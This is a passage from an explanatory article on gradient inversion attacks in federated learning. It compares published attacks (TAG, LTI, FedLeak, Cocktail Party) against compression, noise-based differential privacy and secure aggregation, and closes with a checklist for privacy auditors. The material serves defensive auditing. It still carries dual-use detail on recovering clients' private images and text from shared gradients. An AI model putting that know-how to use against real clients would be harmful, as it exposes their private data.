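Wu and colleagues count a token as recovered only if it is in the right position. In one of their samples, the private sentence is "every senator seems to become more corrupt, as he talks to more lobby". Leaving out sentence markers, TAG returned "every senator seems become more talks to as, he corrupt to more lobby". Every word is there, and a reader could nearly reconstruct the sentence, but only 3 of the 16 positions match, or 19%. Deng and colleagues used a more forgiving measure, the share of the true tokens that the attack recovers. TAG recovered 41% on the base version of BERT, averaged over three collections that included much longer texts than CoLA's. For an auditor worried about names or diagnoses, the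 right words in the wrong order are still a serious leak, so both measures belong in the results.

The other is padding. CoLA's sentences are mostly 5 to 15 words long, and the printed samples fill them out to 16 positions with special tokens (a start marker, an end marker and padding). The sentence about the rope and the pulley has 11 real tokens ("pulley" takes two) and five special ones. LTI got 7 of the 11 real tokens right (64%), or 12 of all 16 (75%) if the special tokens count. An attacker can fill in the start marker without looking at the gradient and can often guess the padding too, but TAG's samples mostly get these positions wrong. The code released by Wu and colleagues has a notebook for the text metrics, Results--Language, and anyone quoting the CoLA figures should check there whether special tokens count. The shuffled-gradient control would also show how much they raise the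 score.

In the UAI version of the paper, LTI recovers between 71 and 90% of the tokens on WikiText. In an earlier version, Wu and colleagues reported a lowest score of 67%, under pruning. LTI recovers more tokens than TAG when there is no defence and when the defence is pruning or noise. Under sign compression, TAG recovers 100% of the tokens and LTI recovers 71%.

In the earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues reported TAG's accuracy in the same test as 0.00% and printed samples in which it recovered no tokens. Both versions describe the adapted objective in the same way, so something else changed, perhaps the code or the search settings. The earlier result showed only that sign compression had stopped one run of one attack, but a reader could reasonably have concluded that it stops optimization-based attacks on text.

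Perfect recovery is less surprising given that the client sends 1.1 million signs, and choosing 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 250 bits. The result that needs explaining is TAG's lower score with the full gradient, which was 74% in the earlier version. Anyone who has the full gradient can discard the magnitudes and run the sign version of the attack, so the full gradient also contains enough information for a perfect score. One plausible reason for the lower score is that TAG's usual objective requires the search to match the few very large coordinates that worried Deng and colleagues, while the sign penalty only requires it to get every sign right.

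LTI's 71% is misleading in the same way. Sign compression protects none of the tokens, but an auditor who ran only LTI would report that it protects more than a quarter of them.

### When a defence seems to help the attacker

On ResNet20 with one image, LTI's MSE is 0.018 with no defence and 0.013 under sign compression. The pictures recovered from compressed gradients are also better by SSIM and LPIPS. On CoLA, LTI's accuracy rises from 62 to 64% under sign compression.

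Sign compression can't have added information. With a batch of one, the server can compute the signs from the full gradient itself, feed them to the inversion model trained on signs, and get an error of 0.013. So the undefended gradient allows an error of 0.013 or lower, and the 0.018 measured on it reflects a weakness in the inversion model. The range of magnitudes may be part of the problem, because a raw gradient has a few huge coordinates and many tiny ones, whereas signs are all the same size.

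This gives auditors a simple check. For a single example, the attacker can imitate sign compression, pruning and added noise, so no defence of this kind should make the best attack more accurate. If turning on a defence lowers the measured error by more than chance would explain, the inversion model needs more training, a better architecture or rescaled inputs. The check doesn't apply to larger batches, because the clients take signs before adding the gradients up. The sum of the signs can't be worked out from the sum of the gradients, so it could in principle reveal something that the sum of the gradients does not.

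The wider consequence is that a measured error bounds the leak from one side only:

lowest error that any attack could reach ≤ error of the attack that was run

A low reconstruction error proves that a defence leaks. LTI's error of 0.012 proves that noise with σ = 0.1 does not hide CIFAR10 pictures from an attacker who has similar data and a copy of LeNet. A high error does not show how well the best possible attack would do, because the tested attack may have used too small a network, a badly tuned search or the wrong objective.

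For that reason, the auditor should run several attacks and keep the best result for each example. The best attack was GI-GIP on undefended LeNet, TAG on compressed WikiText gradients, and LTI in most of the other tests. Enlarging the inversion model and training it for longer, until the error stops falling, also helps. Even then, the error only shows the limit of that kind of network. A network built around the global model's structure, as in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, might do better.

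## How to judge a claim that federated learning is private

A federated system can still leak its users' data when its clients compress their gradients, when they add noise, or when the server sees only a sum over many clients. Operators who call a system private usually give one of these three reasons.

### "Compression protects the data"

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the best case for this claim in *SoK*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They conclude that gradient inversion by an honest-but-curious server is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible".

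Du and colleagues first argue that local training makes the attack harder. In federated averaging, the server receives only the total change in a client's weights. Dividing that change by the learning rate gives the gradient the attacker wants plus the gradients from all later steps, which were computed at weights the server never received. Du and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 with four CIFAR10 images. A search over pixels reached an LPIPS of 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight, and they treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognizable. A search through the outputs of an image generator failed by the fourth step.

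They also attacked nine image classifiers throughout 100 rounds of training, using the method of Geiping and colleagues. For one, VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15. They attribute this to the gradient of a well-trained model changing abruptly when the picture changes slightly, which causes a search to get stuck.

In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR100, compressing gradients with 2-bit quantization, which rounds every value to one of a few levels, stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

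This is good evidence about the attacks they ran, which were the two kinds of search above and ROG, a generator-based attack designed for degraded gradients. None of them is an inversion model trained on defended gradients, and LTI is missing from their table of 38 attacks. The late-round result may not carry over to LTI, because LTI doesn't search when it attacks.

Even if LTI can invert gradients compressed to one bit per coordinate, it may not be able to invert the two-bit gradients here. The quantization method, QSGD, rounds at random and turns most small values into zeros, whereas sign compression keeps a sign for every coordinate. Someone would have to train LTI on QSGD gradients to find out.

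Against quantization, ROG narrowly missed the LPIPS cut-off of 0.1, scoring 0.117 with the same model and dataset as the 5% result. LTI misses that cut-off even on undefended LeNet gradients, where its LPIPS is 0.221.

But the two sets of scores may not be comparable. Wu and colleagues computed LPIPS with a network called VGG, Du and colleagues don't name theirs, and different networks score the same pair of pictures differently. In the LTI tests, GI-GIP's reconstructions from undefended batches of four closely matched the originals, with a PSNR of 23.9 decibels and an SSIM of 0.805, yet their LPIPS was 0.212. Either the scales differ or 0.1 is too strict. LTI's blurring probably worsens its LPIPS too, so changing the network might not close the whole gap.

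Du and colleagues defend using average LPIPS, arguing that pictures in a batch usually come out about equally well, but the average can miss the recovery of a single picture. With batches of 100, the generator-based search had an average LPIPS of 0.132, a failure by their standard, but it still recovered the most exposed picture 8.75% of the time.

Clients with very little data matter a lot in an audit. In the compression tests, the victim held 10 images and trained on them in a single step, while the other 99 clients held 500 each. The researchers chose this set-up to help the attacker, but real systems have such clients too. Someone who has just installed an app may have only ten photographs, and would then get none of the protection that other clients get from training over many local steps.

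The evidence for LTI is limited because Wu and colleagues tested it only on single-step gradients, images of 32 by 32 pixels and batches of at most four. On ResNet20, increasing the batch from one image to four worsened LTI's reconstructions more than any of the defences did. An attacker could in principle simulate the client's local steps when generating training data for the inversion model, but this would take more computation, and Wu and colleagues didn't try it.

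### What newer attacks do in realistic settings

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, presented at the same conference as Du and colleagues' work. Their attack, FedLeak, is a search that needs no auxiliary data. It matches only the half of the gradient coordinates with the largest values, and it damps steps that would overshoot. They argue that earlier searches failed because of poor optimization, and that the gradient usually determines the picture.

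They tested it on microscope images of lung and colon tissue, at 224 by 224 pixels, with a pretrained ResNet10:

| Local steps (batches of 16) | PSNR of FedLeak | PSNR of ROG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

Local steps help, but 12 of them did not stop the leak. Three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions clearly showed the same thing as the original, compared with 0.35% of ROG's. The average LPIPS of those FedLeak reconstructions was 0.345, far above the cut-off that Du and colleagues use. Fan and colleagues don't report what an attacker would score without the gradient, so the volunteers' judgement is easier to interpret than the score of 13.6 decibels.

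They also found that the attack's success changed little after the first few rounds. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports detailed reconstructions at every stage of training. The claim that late-stage models resist attack therefore seems to hold only for older search-based attacks.

The disagreement about compression is over how much it reduces the model's accuracy. With one local step, quantization was the only defence that pushed the quality of FedLeak's reconstructions below 10 decibels, and it left the model with 10% accuracy. Guessing among the dataset's five classes would give 20%, so training had evidently broken down. Fan and colleagues tested 4-bit and 1-bit quantization, but not the 2-bit setting that Du and colleagues recommend.

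Adaptive optimizers such as Adam give less protection than they once seemed to. *Gradient Inversion Attacks Beyond SGD* describes a rule for recovering labels from the optimizer's update and a search that matches the update instead of the gradient. The search also beats ordinary gradient matching when clients use plain SGD.

For language models, Du and colleagues point to the large batches used in real training, up to 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3, and to clients that send updates for only a small part of the model. Both are serious obstacles for LTI, which Wu and colleagues tested on 16 tokens at a time. Du and colleagues also expect text generation to be harder to attack than classification, but it was easier in the LTI tests.

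An operator who relies on compression to protect privacy should show results from attacks trained or tuned for that exact compression. Operators should do the same for newer defences such as *SVDefense* (2025), which uses singular value decomposition, a way of splitting a matrix into components ranked by size.

### "We add noise, so we have differential privacy"

Differential privacy compares what a client might send from two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For every set S of possible outputs, it requires

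Pr[output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output from D′ is in S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. Noise can only achieve this if one example has a limited effect on the gradient. Clients therefore clip first: they shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C down to C, then add the noise.

Wu and colleagues write that their Gaussian noise gives differential privacy with ε proportional to 1/σ. But they never mention clipping, and their published commands set a noise level but no clipping length. Without a limit on gradient length, adding noise with σ = 0.1 does not guarantee any finite ε.

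Suppose the clients did clip to length 1. Write Δ for the furthest that one example can move the gradient. A standard formula then gives

ε = Δ² / (2σ²) + (Δ/σ) · √(2 ln(1/δ))

Adding or removing an example moves the gradient by at most 1. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 50 and the second is 48, so ε is about 98. Replacing an example can move the gradient by as much as 2, which makes ε about 296. Replacement is the right comparison because each client adds noise to its own gradient and the server is trying to learn which picture the client holds.

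With an ε of 98, an output can be 10⁴² times as likely under one dataset as under another, which is no meaningful privacy guarantee even for the single round it covers. If a client sends 100 such gradients computed from the same example, ε rises to about 5,500. The formula gives an ε of about 500,000 for a single round with the noise used in the CoLA test (σ = 0.001).

The ε reported for a given amount of noise also depends on the formula used to calculate it. Fan and colleagues drop the first term, which would give an ε of 48 for the same noise, but this simplification is valid only when ε is small. An auditor can't check an operator's ε unless the operator also reports σ, C, δ and the definition of "one example".

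LTI overcame noise with σ = 0.1, but it didn't defeat differential privacy at any useful strength, and it may not even defeat the version with ε = 98. Across LeNet's 15,000 coordinates, that noise has a total length of about 12. If the unclipped gradients were much longer than 1, clipping them to that length would have made the noise far stronger relative to the gradients. Fan and colleagues clipped the gradients and combined the noise with another defence, and FedLeak recovered nothing useful once σ reached about 0.05, half the level that LTI overcame.

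Wu and colleagues argue that ε may describe real leakage more tightly than people had thought. An ε sets an upper limit on leakage, while an attack shows how much leaks at least. Because every known attack had failed even at noise levels where ε was enormous, the limit looked far too pessimistic, and some people concluded that weak noise was enough in practice. LTI narrows the gap between the two by showing more leakage than earlier attacks did, but Wu and colleagues didn't compute an ε, so they can't say by how much.

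A year before LTI appeared at UAI, its co-author Chuan Guo had worked on the other side of the problem. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, proved a minimum error for reconstruction attacks. For pixels between 0 and 1 it is

MSE ≥ 1 / (4(e^r − 1))

Here r is the strength of the guarantee in Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits an average over outputs. For Gaussian noise, r is Δ²/σ², or 400 in the example above, so the minimum error is practically zero. To guarantee an error of 0.063, the error of a blank picture on CIFAR10, σ would have to be about 1.6.

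Even that guarantee covers only unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions would average out to the true picture if the client drew the noise repeatedly. LTI is biased because it pulls uncertain pixels towards the average picture. An attacker who always returns a blank rectangle is also biased. Guo and colleagues derive a tighter bound from Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the output depends on each example, and report a minimum error of 0.1 for a CIFAR10 model with 64% accuracy. A blank rectangle has a lower error than that, even though the attacker needs no gradient to produce it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers use prior knowledge and are unlikely to be unbiased.

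Their experiments also show that some training examples can leak far more than others. They attacked a simple digit classifier with so little noise that r was 2.5 million, using an attacker who knew every training example except the target. Some digits were recovered perfectly and others not at all. A huge ε therefore means that somebody may be exposed, though often most people are not. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, bound the success of attackers who have prior knowledge. They found that two training set-ups with the same ε can differ a good deal in how easily an attacker reconstructs the data, so it helps to ask for a reconstruction bound as well as an ε.

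Compression can also provide differential privacy. In *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Learning Through Numerical Mechanism Design* (Guo, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2023), the client rounds its values at random, with probabilities chosen so that the compressed message itself satisfies differential privacy. Sign compression and pruning lack this randomness, so they don't provide the same guarantee.

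### "Aggregation hides individuals"

Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence that secure aggregation works. With 12 local steps and batches of 16, the FedLeak attack performed much worse when two clients' updates were summed, and it failed with three, whose combined update covered 576 images. In each round, the cryptography took about 700 seconds per client, compared with 2.6 seconds for training.

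Du and colleagues add a counting argument that if a batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters, some other batch produces the same gradient. For LeNet on CIFAR10, this happens at about five pictures. This doesn't establish privacy, because the other batch might look almost identical to the real one, or like random static that any attacker would reject.

Some attacks are designed to recover individual inputs from a summed gradient. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the gradient of a fully connected layer is a set of weighted mixtures of the layer's inputs. Separating these inputs is the same problem as separating voices recorded by several microphones at a party, and the paper solves it the same way, with independent component analysis, which looks for the unmixed signals that are the most statistically independent of one another.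 The attack worked on batches of up to 1,024, with a server that follows the protocol. FedLeak's failure at 576 images is therefore a limit of FedLeak, not of attacks in general, although those images had also gone through 12 local steps.

A sum can also cover fewer people than it seems to. If the server controls some of the clients, it can subtract their updates. Fan and colleagues note that a malicious server can send out altered weights that remove the other clients' gradients from the total. The server may also see the same client in many rounds. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage accumulated over rounds as one way attacks have expanded.

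Aggregation is most valuable when combined with noise. Suppose 1,000 clients each clip one example's gradient to length 1 and add noise with σ = 0.1, as before. If the server sees only the sum, the total noise has σ of about 3.2, and ε for adding or removing one example falls from 98 to about 1.6. An auditor can then calculate how well the sum hides individuals, provided the clients add their noise honestly and the server cannot get around the cryptography.

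### A checklist for an auditor

1. Find out exactly what leaves the client: a gradient or new weights, from which optimizer, after how many steps and on how many examples. Then find out whether the server sees it alone or in a sum.
2. Test the client with the least data, in both early and late rounds.
3. Train an inversion model on updates that have been through the same local training and the same defence, using the best auxiliary data an attacker could plausibly get. Run the strongest current search as well.
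4. Report several measures, the score of an attacker without the gradient, and the worst cases. Have people look at the pictures.
5. If the operator claims differential privacy, ask for C, σ, δ, the number of rounds and the definition of "one example", and recompute ε.
6. If the operator relies on aggregation, ask for the smallest number of clients in any sum, and how many of them the server could control.
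7. If every attack fails, write down which attacks failed and at what settings. Use the word "guarantee" only for something that somebody has proved.
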